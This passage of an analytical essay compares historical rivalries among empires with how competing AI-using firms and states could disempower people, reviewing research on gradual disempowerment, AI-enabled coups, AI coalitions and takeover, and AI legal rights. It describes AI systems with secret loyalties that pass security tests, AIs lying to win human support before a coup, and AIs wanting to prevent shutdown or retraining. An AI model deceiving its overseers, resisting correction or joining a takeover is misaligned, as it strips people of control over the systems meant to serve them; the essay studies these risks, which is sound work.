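In January 1896, Britain and France reached a narrower agreement, each promising not to send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. In *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, explained that they had chosen this area because it affected Britain's commercial interests, and insisted that Siam's rights to the rest of its territory were just as good. Within weeks, the Siamese legation in London tested him by advertising for Englishmen to serve as Siamese commissioners near the French possessions. The Foreign Office replied that Britain would not allow it.

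The UK Foreign Office's *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* (1904) confirmed the arrangement and recognised British influence west of the central river basin. Siam had already ceded Laos under threat of force. According to Country Studies, Siam gave up Battambang and Siem Reap in 1907 and four Malay states in 1909. It received a large railway loan and jurisdiction over British subjects in Siam in exchange for the Malay states.

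Jeshurun stresses that Britain and France settled Siam's independence without consulting its government. He also concedes that European archives can't show how much the Siamese diplomats achieved. The outcome suited both empires, and it might have been different if central Siam had mattered less to British trade.

### Ethiopia's rifles

Ethiopia relied much less on another country's protection. In 1889 its new emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic version allowed him to conduct foreign relations through Italy, but the Italian version required him to. Italy then announced a protectorate over Ethiopia to the other European powers, under the notification rule agreed at Berlin. Menelik wrote to their rulers to reject the claim and later renounced the treaty.

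By then Menelik had been buying modern weapons for years. Italy had supplied some of them when he was a regional king and it hoped to use him against the previous emperor. French traders sold him many more through their ports on the Red Sea coast, and Russia helped too. The European powers had tried to prevent this kind of trade with their Brussels agreement of 1890, which, as Craven notes, restricted sales of firearms in Africa. But France had little wish to see Italy control Ethiopia, and having one willing seller mattered more to Menelik than most governments' agreement not to sell.

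On 1 March 1896 an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000 defeated an Italian force of under 20,000 near the town of Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year but kept its coastal colony of Eritrea. Rivalry among Europeans had helped to arm the Ethiopians, but they raised and fed the army and won the battle themselves.

The same rivalry helped Ethiopia much less forty years later. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas. Britain and France wanted Italian support against Germany, so they were reluctant to confront Italy. Arms embargoes hurt Ethiopia more than Italy, which made its own weapons. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941, after Britain and Italy had gone to war with each other.

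### What support is worth to a rival

A simple auction helps explain why the same people could do well in one decade and badly in the next. Suppose two rival powers would each gain 100 from a weaker nation's help, and the nation could inflict a loss of 20 on anyone who tried to take its land. While the powers compete, the nation can ask either one for nearly 100. If one power is defeated, or the two agree not to bid against each other, the nation can get only about 20, which is what a power would pay to avoid that loss.

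The Seneca did well in the 1750s because they had soldiers that Britain needed and a French fort nearby, so their refusal to fight was believable. The Mohawk had soldiers too, but their villages were among British settlers, so going over to France would have been far more dangerous. Most African rulers had a signature to offer, which lost much of its value once they gave it.

Learning the stronger side's techniques raises the 20, however long the rivalry lasts. Menelik's army made Ethiopia hard to conquer regardless of France's position. Siam's King Chulalongkorn reorganised his government with European advisers, which made the country harder to portray as ungoverned, although he was never in a position to defeat France. The advantage has to be maintained. By 1935 Ethiopia was fighting aircraft with too few modern weapons.

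A weaker people is best placed to benefit from a rivalry between stronger powers if the rivalry lasts and the weaker people has something a rival needs, can plausibly give it to someone else, and can learn the methods that make its opponents strong. These conditions come from a few famous cases that also differed in other ways, including disease, terrain and population size, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as a law.

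### Tlaxcala and division on the weaker side

Weaker peoples can also compete for a stronger power's favour. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by the Aztec empire, first fought him and then joined him against the Aztecs, its old enemy. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states helped him besiege Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which fell in 1521 after smallpox had killed many of its people.

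Division within the weaker side helped the Spaniards here, but this case is little evidence of what happens when the stronger side is divided. Tlaxcala's choice was reasonable for people who had been fighting the Aztecs for generations and couldn't know what would follow. Tlaxcala gained privileges under Spanish rule, including considerable self-government, but not independence, and Spain needed Tlaxcala less once the Aztec empire was gone.

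The Spaniards were divided as well. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Cortés. According to Spanish accounts, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez, which would have been a sensible attempt to play one against the other. But Cortés defeated Narváez within weeks, too soon for the Aztecs to use the rivalry, and became stronger because most of the beaten soldiers joined him.

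The stronger and weaker sides can both be divided at the same time. In West Africa, Britain had treaties with the major Yoruba states, but the wider Yoruba area was politically fractured. Paine and colleagues point out that this fracturing allowed France to make credible claims in the western part of the area.

### How far the rivals coordinated

| Case | How the stronger powers stood toward one another | Result for the weaker side |
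|---|---|---|
| Partition of Africa | Shared exclusion, plus agreements on particular borders | Almost all lost independence, though some influenced the borders |
| China, 1842–1900 | Shared exclusion, with a short alliance in 1900 | Kept most territory but lost control of tariffs and some ports |
| Haudenosaunee, 1754–1760 | Open hostility | Kept their autonomy and earned payments, but lost food and forest in the east |
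| Siam, 1893–1909 | Near war, then a partial agreement | Kept its independence and lost its outer territories |
| Ethiopia, 1889–1896 | Rivalry, with shared rules that some powers evaded | Kept its independence and lost the Eritrean coast |
| Aztecs, 1519–1521 | Brief open hostility among Spaniards, then one force | Lost the empire |

The partition of Africa shows that being able to bargain doesn't guarantee a weaker side's safety. Rival powers can displace people who negotiate, sign treaties and understand what is happening to them.

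But the European powers followed common rules and signed border treaties with one another, so the partition doesn't show that pure hostility is enough to displace people who can bargain. The same is true of China.

The Mohawk and Oneida come closest to a counterexample. They lost hunting grounds and fisheries to an army while Britain and France were at war, which required no agreement between the two empires. Yet they kept much of their homeland until the fighting ended. Peoples who could bargain often fared best while the stronger powers were openly hostile to each other, and their greatest losses tended to come after one rival won or the rivals made terms.

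## How rival firms and states using AI could leave people without power

The Seneca could bargain in the 1750s because Britain and France were both short of soldiers. In the auction example, rivalry between the powers let a weaker nation ask nearly 100 for its help. If machines gave the same help for 5, no power would pay people more than 5, however bitter the rivalry. People could then charge only for not causing trouble, and machines that guard and police might lower that price too.

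Most people today are in a much better position than the apes were, because firms compete for workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and at least some consent. The mechanism that displaced the apes works when rivals gain by taking something and don't have to answer to anyone for the loss. Firms and states that use AI still have to answer to people, so their competition doesn't yet have the same structure. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how that could change.

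### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, the state and culture mostly give people things they want. People partly ensure this by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

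In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee mainly because they are paid, and the customer can pay because she does useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. The economy serves people largely because people do most of the producing and buying.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse to shoot. A government that can fund itself from oil depends less on its citizens, and political scientists have found that such "rentier states" can often ignore them. Norway is an exception. It was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, though it also still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

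Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear when their community fails. This protection is weak, as many harmful ideologies have shown, but it has limited how harmful an idea can be and still last.

| System | What people contribute now | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending from wages | AI labour, and purchases by automated firms |
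| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and voluntary compliance | Taxes on AI profits, automated forces and administration |
| Culture | Making, choosing and passing on ideas | Content that AI systems make, select and pass on |

### How competition could remove the need for people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI may be able to do that work too. An employer can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, run it day and night, and avoid the minimum wages and payroll taxes of human staff. Once a job looks likely to be automated, firms and students have less reason to invest in the skills for it, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

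Competition matters most when a firm decides whether to keep people in charge. Two imaginary firms start out the same size. One lets AI systems make its decisions and grows by 20% a year, while the other has people review every important decision and grows by 15%. The cautious firm's share of their combined size falls to 30% after 20 years and about 11% after 50. The growth rates are invented, but any lasting difference eventually has the same effect. The cautious firm's managers could end up with little say over the industry even if they were right about the risks.

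States face a similar choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate their armies, economic planning and administration for fear of falling behind one another. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in control, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

The connections that let the state, the economy and culture correct one another can also spread damage between them. Governments regulate firms and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent their profits for decades on influencing both laws and attitudes. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and they would have more money to oppose it as they replaced more workers.

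Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it for money. They would have to trust the state to keep serving them even though it needed them less than before.

Standard economic measures might look excellent the whole time people are losing power. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case in which people become richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that a long, comfortable period might come first. He expects the dangerous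 phase to come when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short again.

None of this requires an agreement among AIs. A firm can replace its accountants with software without its competitors' consent, and that software doesn't need to coordinate with any other software. Every AI system could do exactly what its user asked. The firms and their AI systems act in parallel, and much of the harm is an externality, since the firm saves the wages while the workers' loss of political leverage affects everyone who relied on that leverage.

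The argument holds only if AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost everything that gives them leverage. If hospitals, armies or voters kept insisting on people for some essential work, those people would still have bargaining power. The pressure to compete must also be stronger than the reasons for keeping control. Kulveit and colleagues give many reasons why this pressure exists, but they do not measure how strong it is.

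### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a partly gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure. A police force, for example, might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. If all of society were run this way, the figures could keep improving while people understood and controlled less and less. Christiano also warned that training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and that these might end in a sudden breakdown.

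In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about multipolar failure, meaning a catastrophe in a world with many powerful actors and no dominant one. In his story, companies automate their management to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because they close deals faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. Once the web can sustain itself, its members have no commercial reason to look after people, either as workers or as customers. In 2024 Critch estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of other risks from AI.

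The production web closely resembles the competition model in which extra rivals leave less room for the weaker side. Its companies can compete fiercely. They trade because each gains, and the harm to people is a side effect.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that if firms keep and copy the AI systems that gain the most money and influence, selfish systems may spread even if nobody wanted them. But people bred wolves into dogs, so selection doesn't always favour the traits that make an animal dangerous. The outcome depends on who chooses which systems survive and how much choice competition leaves them.

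### All of humanity, or everyone outside a small group

"People lose power" can mean that nearly everyone loses it to a few humans with powerful AI, or that every human loses it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes these outcomes. He calls humanity disenfranchised when humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By this definition, a dictator who ruled the world through obedient machines would leave nearly everyone powerless but would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making those decisions.

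Only the loss of power by all humans matches what happened to the apes, because no group of gorillas kept control of central Africa or its resources. Rule by a few people with AI looks more like the partition of Africa, where some humans took control from others. The difference matters for judging the risk to the species, but it would probably matter little to people outside the ruling group, who would lose power either way.

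Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from two other kinds of loss. AI systems dominate people if they hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitate people if they take away their ability to build a good life. People can suffer one of these losses without the others. A well-fed population with good hospitals could have no say in anything that mattered, and a galaxy-wide AI civilisation might leave humans in charge of only the Earth.

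He also points out that AI systems would have a reason to control people only if they were strong enough to overpower humans but still weak enough to want human labour or fear human resistance. Far more capable systems might leave people alone. But people could still lose the resources they live on, because an AI can take land without wanting anything from the people who use it, just as miners in Congo took gorilla habitat without needing the gorillas' labour.

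Most of Bales's analysis concerns AIs that pursue large-scale goals over long periods, though he thinks the evidence that such systems will exist is speculative. In his footnotes, he allows that many systems with modest goals could together take so much that people were left with too little, as a swarm of locusts strips a field. He sets this case aside because he considers it complex enough to need its own paper, but it is the one closest to how people displaced the apes.

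Several critics think power is more likely to end up with a few humans than with none. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a tentative response to the paper, accepts that most people could lose their influence once governments and firms no longer need their work. But it says it is much harder to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems did what they wanted. It roughly guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite obedient AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

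Duvenaud is much more pessimistic, and sees a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But even he told Wiblin that gradual disempowerment will most likely get only part of the way before misaligned AI takes over or something faster happens. The slow process could therefore matter mainly because it leaves people less able to deal with a sudden one.

### The short route to rule by a few

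A small group might take power rather than wait for economic change to provide it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

Coups normally need many helpers. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working and other army units have to stay out of the way. People in all these positions sometimes refuse, and that has been one of the main limits on rulers. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove it:

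- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass security tests and later act for one person.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Secret loyalties could spread from one generation of AI to the next. If a company's AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a single order to the current generation might make later ones secretly loyal to whoever gave it. Perhaps nobody outside the company could tell by the time an army bought them. Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, though these are much cruder than the systems a coup would need.

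Such a workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough hardware for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of how many the human brain performs run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second. If an AI system could match a person with the same amount of calculation, the company could run between a million and ten billion such systems at once. The range is wide because nobody knows how much calculation the brain's work requires.

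Several rival countries could each fall to a coup by a different small group, leaving their populations without any power while the new rulers remained enemies. Each coup would be a unified act, not an example of displacement by rivals, but the groups and their AIs wouldn't need to be allied with those in other countries. Competition would also encourage each army to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone had tested them properly.

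Having several rival AI projects does help prevent coups within a country. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger much greater if one project is far ahead of the rest. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and AI companies to share their best systems with independent bodies that can check on the companies. If a president's drones come from three companies, he has to corrupt all three or attempt a coup with only some of the drones. So having more rival AI companies may lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of gradual disempowerment.

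### What present evidence shows

If the hypothesis is right, competition should already be leading firms to adopt AI even when doing so harms others. One example is American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that firms choose these models because they are cheap, perform nearly as well as the leading models and are easy to customise, and that no American open-weight model matches this combination.

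According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb's customised versions of a Chinese model help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely these models are used.

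The committees' two Republican chairmen compare this with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The chairmen expect that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions, Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

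This is good evidence that firms adopt useful technology without giving much weight to a risk that falls mostly on the country as a whole, but weak evidence that people are losing power to AI. Managers chose these models, and Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is inconvenient but far from irreversible. The chairmen also want firms to switch to American AI, which would not make the firms less dependent on AI in general.

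AI companies are also handing their own work to AI. Anthropic's model Claude now writes much of the company's code. Falling behind a rival is most damaging in this kind of work, so this fits the hypothesis well. But people still direct the work and set the company's aims. A more revealing test would be whether Anthropic could now return the work to people and still keep up with its competitors.

Large job losses to AI would show only part of the process. A call-centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot still has a vote, and may have savings or a union. The hypothesis predicts that these forms of influence will also weaken, which employment figures don't measure.

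*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Severe cases also became more frequent over time, and users tended to rate conversations of this kind more highly.

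Those ratings matter because a company that trains its AI to please customers could unintentionally make the problem worse. But the study measured the potential for harm within individual conversations. A person who lets a chatbot write a message to her partner has given up some control over her own life. That is different from a population losing control of its government, which current evidence doesn't show.

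### If AI systems obey their owners

The most serious objection to the full version of the hypothesis is that people can lose their jobs and still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages of their own, the income from their work goes to the humans who own the capital. Those owners could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

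An owner can also benefit from her AI's decisions without supervising each one. She can tell it to make as much money as possible and later spend the proceeds as she likes. The cautious firm in the earlier example fell behind because human review slowed it down every year. Suppose instead that it gives up a tenth of its size once to make its AI reliable, then grows as fast as its rival. It would keep about 47% of their combined size indefinitely. Much of the disagreement is about whether human control causes a one-time loss or slows growth every year.

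Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is worth only as much as the state that enforces it. Income can also flow in someone's name without giving that person much say. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend the revenue. Kulveit thinks a government's AI systems would serve the institution itself, and that its official leaders could end up approving whatever the systems proposed.

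Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II. If this is the right comparison, people would lose control to AI in a fight, or under the threat of one.

Duvenaud prefers the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He admits to Wiblin that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small income from the machine economy forever.

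These examples show that formal ownership and titles don't guarantee influence. But the people who took power from kings and aristocrats had ambitions of their own, and a truly obedient AI would not. The owners' position looks fairly secure if their systems obey, but much less secure if the systems are even slightly misaligned in ways the owners can't detect. Whether the systems obey matters less to the majority who own little, because they would depend on the goodwill of owners and governments in either case.

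### Whether people would notice and resist

If people lose power slowly, they have time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and can use powerful AI to help. With a coup or sudden takeover, it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious.

People can probably reverse early losses of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that delegating decisions to AI doesn't in itself disempower people permanently. They may still have the right to overrule the system, another way of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if every realistic means of reversing it disappears.

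People need influence to regain influence. If citizens notice after thirty years that their government no longer depends on them, they will have to persuade that same government to change. There may also be few people left who can do the work without AI. The chance to fix the problem will therefore end before disaster comes, and nobody can say how long before.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the hypothesis portrays people as far too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or status tend to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI.

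Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and movements opposed to it. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers. Fear of advanced AI could change how the technology develops before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, so predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of any account in which society drifts towards disaster without resistance. But Jedlička also notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios much less. So resistance will probably work best while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

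Duvenaud also expects more protest, but he thinks governments would respond by restricting civil liberties to stay in control. Governments can tolerate road blockades when most people have to be at work the next day, but he thinks they would not if 30% or 40% of the population had no jobs and plenty of time to campaign. They would also have less to lose from the restrictions, because the economy would no longer depend on people moving about freely.

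Jedlička also argues that AI will spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. He is right that this makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. But if Europe keeps people in charge and grows more slowly as a result, it may end up like the cautious firm, governing itself well but steadily losing influence over everyone else. Resistance in one country protects people there only as long as that country can withstand pressure from others.

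### Attempts at joint limits

Kulveit and colleagues regard national limits on AI mainly as stopgaps unless other countries adopt them too. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property and taxing AI profits. Each measure has an economic cost, and the higher the cost, the stronger the temptation to evade the measure.

Perhaps only a few parties would have to agree. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects a small number of states and companies to lead in AI, and says their leaders could cooperate because they would deal with one another repeatedly. A leader who broke an agreement one year could expect retaliation the next. Truthful AI advisers could also warn all of them where competition was heading.

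The same essay describes how this could fail. Each country might want its own AI to inspect the other's AI before trusting its promises. The inspecting AI would need access to the other's training data and code, and could pass secrets back to its own country. Neither country would let in an AI that it hadn't already inspected, so neither inspection could start.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written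 statements released after the talks.

An unwritten promise about military decisions would be hard to enforce, and it would leave most of the process untouched, since both countries could keep it and still automate their factories, tax offices and police forces as fast as they liked. But the two rivals have publicly accepted that some limits are in their common interest, and the incident channel could give them practice in sharing information.

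On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. *The Science Diplomat* reported that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

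Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the command's target start date, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their draft.

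## Whether rival AI systems would side with humans or shut them out

The limits that governments are now discussing assume that people direct the machines on each side. But even if some AI systems began to pursue their own aims, people might not have to face them alone. If one system turned on its owner, many others would still be working for people, and some might have their own reasons to stop it. The comparison with apes may fail here, because gorillas never had humans working under their direction.

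### Competition as a safeguard

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expects AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, with many suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices, and these systems gradually taking over particular tasks. He argues that people mostly harm one another through ordinary relationships, such as those between landlord and tenant or between two armies. Competition limits the harm, because a tenant can move out and an army has to consider the other armies that might oppose it. Hanson sees no reason why this should stop working when AI fills some of the roles, since a clever AI would have clever AI competitors and people would have AI advisers.

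He also thinks losing control of an AI is a familiar kind of problem. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but human managers and generals sometimes defy their superiors too, and the usual safeguards mostly work. When one company loses control of its AI, the others suffer little harm. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars and planes, liability insurance can cover their losses.

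The point about bystanders is the weakest part of the argument. Insurance makes a driver careful because the person he injures can sue. It doesn't help people who have no claim in court, such as workers who lose political leverage as many firms automate. Hanson considers the fear that AI could push society out of a fragile stable state, but he regards this as a worry about change in general. His argument addresses revolts and coalitions, and it has much less force against parallel action, in which every AI may stay under its owner's control.

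### Horses and Atlantis

In an online exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, Hanson said he could believe that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He noted that horses lost out to humans, but horses hadn't built humans, and no human had started out serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo replied that horses lost largely because they were so bad at coordinating, and that people will be just as bad at it compared with AIs. He agreed that building the AIs is a huge advantage for people, but only if they use it to give the AIs suitable aims or limit their abilities.

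He then described an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs surround it, so no army can land without permission. The Atlanteans are farmers with ancient Greek technology and large deposits of coal, oil and gold. Their religion forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas, although they may use European tools and guns. They buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1, run nearly the whole economy and handle the weapons better than the Atlanteans do. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their power, and perhaps their lives, long before then, even though every European arrived on terms that Atlanteans chose.

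The story is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the two religious laws. They rule out learning the stronger side's methods, which helped Ethiopia and Siam. Kokotajlo included them because he expects people to be unable to keep up with AIs however hard they try. The Europeans also arrive with their own ambitions, which an obedient AI would not have. Atlantis is therefore a good analogy for misaligned AI, but not for AI that does what its owners want.

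Kokotajlo doesn't say how the Europeans on Atlantis get on with one another. At least some of them would have to ally to stage a coup. But the Atlanteans could also lose control without a coup, if each estate manager and banker gradually stopped consulting owners who couldn't follow the accounts. This could happen even if the managers and bankers were bitter competitors.

In his direct argument about AI, Kokotajlo imagined several AIs and humanity deciding whom to fight. The humans might join all the AIs but one and defeat it, but the winners would then have to choose the next victim. As AIs grow stronger, human support is worth less to any of them, and a side that doesn't have to worry about human casualties has an advantage in war. An AI that needed human support early on could get it by lying. Kokotajlo thought that even AIs that coordinated only as well as humans would probably join a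 coup once it had a high chance of success.

He gave several reasons for expecting AIs to coordinate better than that. People coordinate far less well than is possible, AIs could use methods that people can't, and human societies have organised on ever larger scales. Developers might be able to train AIs to cooperate badly by rewarding them for betraying one another, but he doubted that this would happen by default.

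The historical trend supports something weaker than a coalition of AIs. A reader noted that each better-organised society in Kokotajlo's examples could defeat outsiders but hadn't made peace with its equals. Kokotajlo allowed that AIs might compete furiously, or even fight, and still exclude people from any deal they reached. Hanson's doubts about a coalition don't rule that out.

### What a sudden takeover would need

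Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat all of humanity relies on there being a very large number of AIs. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He also considered the objection that AIs in many hands would keep one another in check. He answered that this doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, because then only the total strength of AIs and of humans matters.

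Copies that worked loyally for competing customers wouldn't meet that condition, so nobody could treat their combined numbers as a single force.

A sudden violent takeover probably needs either an alliance or one attacker far stronger than everyone else. The attackers have to overcome governments and other AIs before they can respond, and any AI that stood to lose would have a reason to warn others or fight back. Slow displacement may not give a rival AI that reason. An AI that would help a government resist an invasion has no obvious motive to stop another firm from building a data centre on farmland.

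Violence short of a takeover would need even less coordination. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* answers the objection that AIs couldn't fight humanity without a government of their own. They might build one gradually, starting with strikes at the companies that employ them, then pooling money for research and setting up schemes for mutual protection. But they might not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars, and even poorly coordinated AIs could disrupt a human government through guerrilla warfare, especially in a country with weak institutions.

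Disrupting a government is much less than replacing it, but rival AIs could do lasting harm without combining their forces if they wrecked the police, courts and power stations that people depend on. Eastern Congo's gorillas similarly suffered because many armed groups, none of them in control, had driven out the rangers who protected them.

### Why law might be cheaper than war

Barnett thinks people who worry about AI often misunderstand his view of coordination. He expects some AIs to become much better at coordinating than humans, but he thinks this ability will grow gradually and vary from one AI to another. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. So he thinks people don't have to solve the problem of a perfectly united AI bloc, because none will exist while they are in charge.

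Barnett also expects AIs to have good reasons to obey the law. When actors differ in power and values, trade and compromise usually serve even the strongest better than fighting does. AIs could become vastly richer than people by selling their work, and would then gain as little from robbing people as Jeff Bezos would from robbing someone on the minimum wage. AIs that owned property would want secure property rights, and if they helped to take everything from humans, they might wonder who would be next. Barnett compares this with the way societies treat people over 80. Younger people could take their savings, but they don't, partly because doing so would make everyone else's savings less safe. AIs will be in a similar position to old people as newer models overtake them.

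One critic asked Barnett to imagine AIs that care about humans as little as humans care about flies, and that obey laws only as far as other AIs enforce them. People would then have almost nothing to offer, and the raw material in their cities would be worth more than their labour. Barnett answered that people could still own capital and receive pensions, and that AIs might enforce these claims because they themselves benefit from a stable legal system. He admitted that a war between AIs could be terrible for people, but called it a failure of the institutions that keep the peace and thought it misleading to treat it mainly as a technical problem of misalignment.

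The comparison with the elderly offers limited reassurance, because almost everyone has old relatives and expects to grow old, and old people vote. An AI that feared becoming outdated could support a rule that protected outdated AIs but not people. Barnett's argument against an alliance also depends on a separate claim, that AIs' rules will continue to count people as owners.

People can lose influence even where law prevents theft. Barnett objected to calling it a catastrophe if AIs owned 99.99% of the universe and the remaining 0.01% made every human far richer than today. He has a point, since nobody in that future would have to be poor or afraid. But humans would have far less power than the AIs, and their share would be safe only while the AIs chose to respect it.

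War can also break out when both sides would be better off with a deal. Suppose humans and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. Fighting would leave each side with 40% of the resources on average, so both should prefer an even split. Goldstein gives several reasons they might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure. They may also find it hard to agree on the kinds of limits human enemies can set, such as sparing each other's cities, because an AI may not have any cities.

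Shifts in power can also make peace harder to keep. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 80%. If war would be as destructive later as now, humans could expect 16% from fighting later, against 40% from fighting now. The AIs might promise to keep to an even split, but they will soon be able to demand much more, so the humans have a reason to attack while they still can. If AIs improve gradually, as Barnett assumes, such an attack is less likely, because small changes in power leave more time to renegotiate.

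### Giving AIs contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. The law now treats an AI as its maker's property, so the maker can switch it off or retrain it whenever its aims turn out to be wrong. A capable AI with aims of its own would want to prevent this, and governments would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game with these invented payoffs:

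| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

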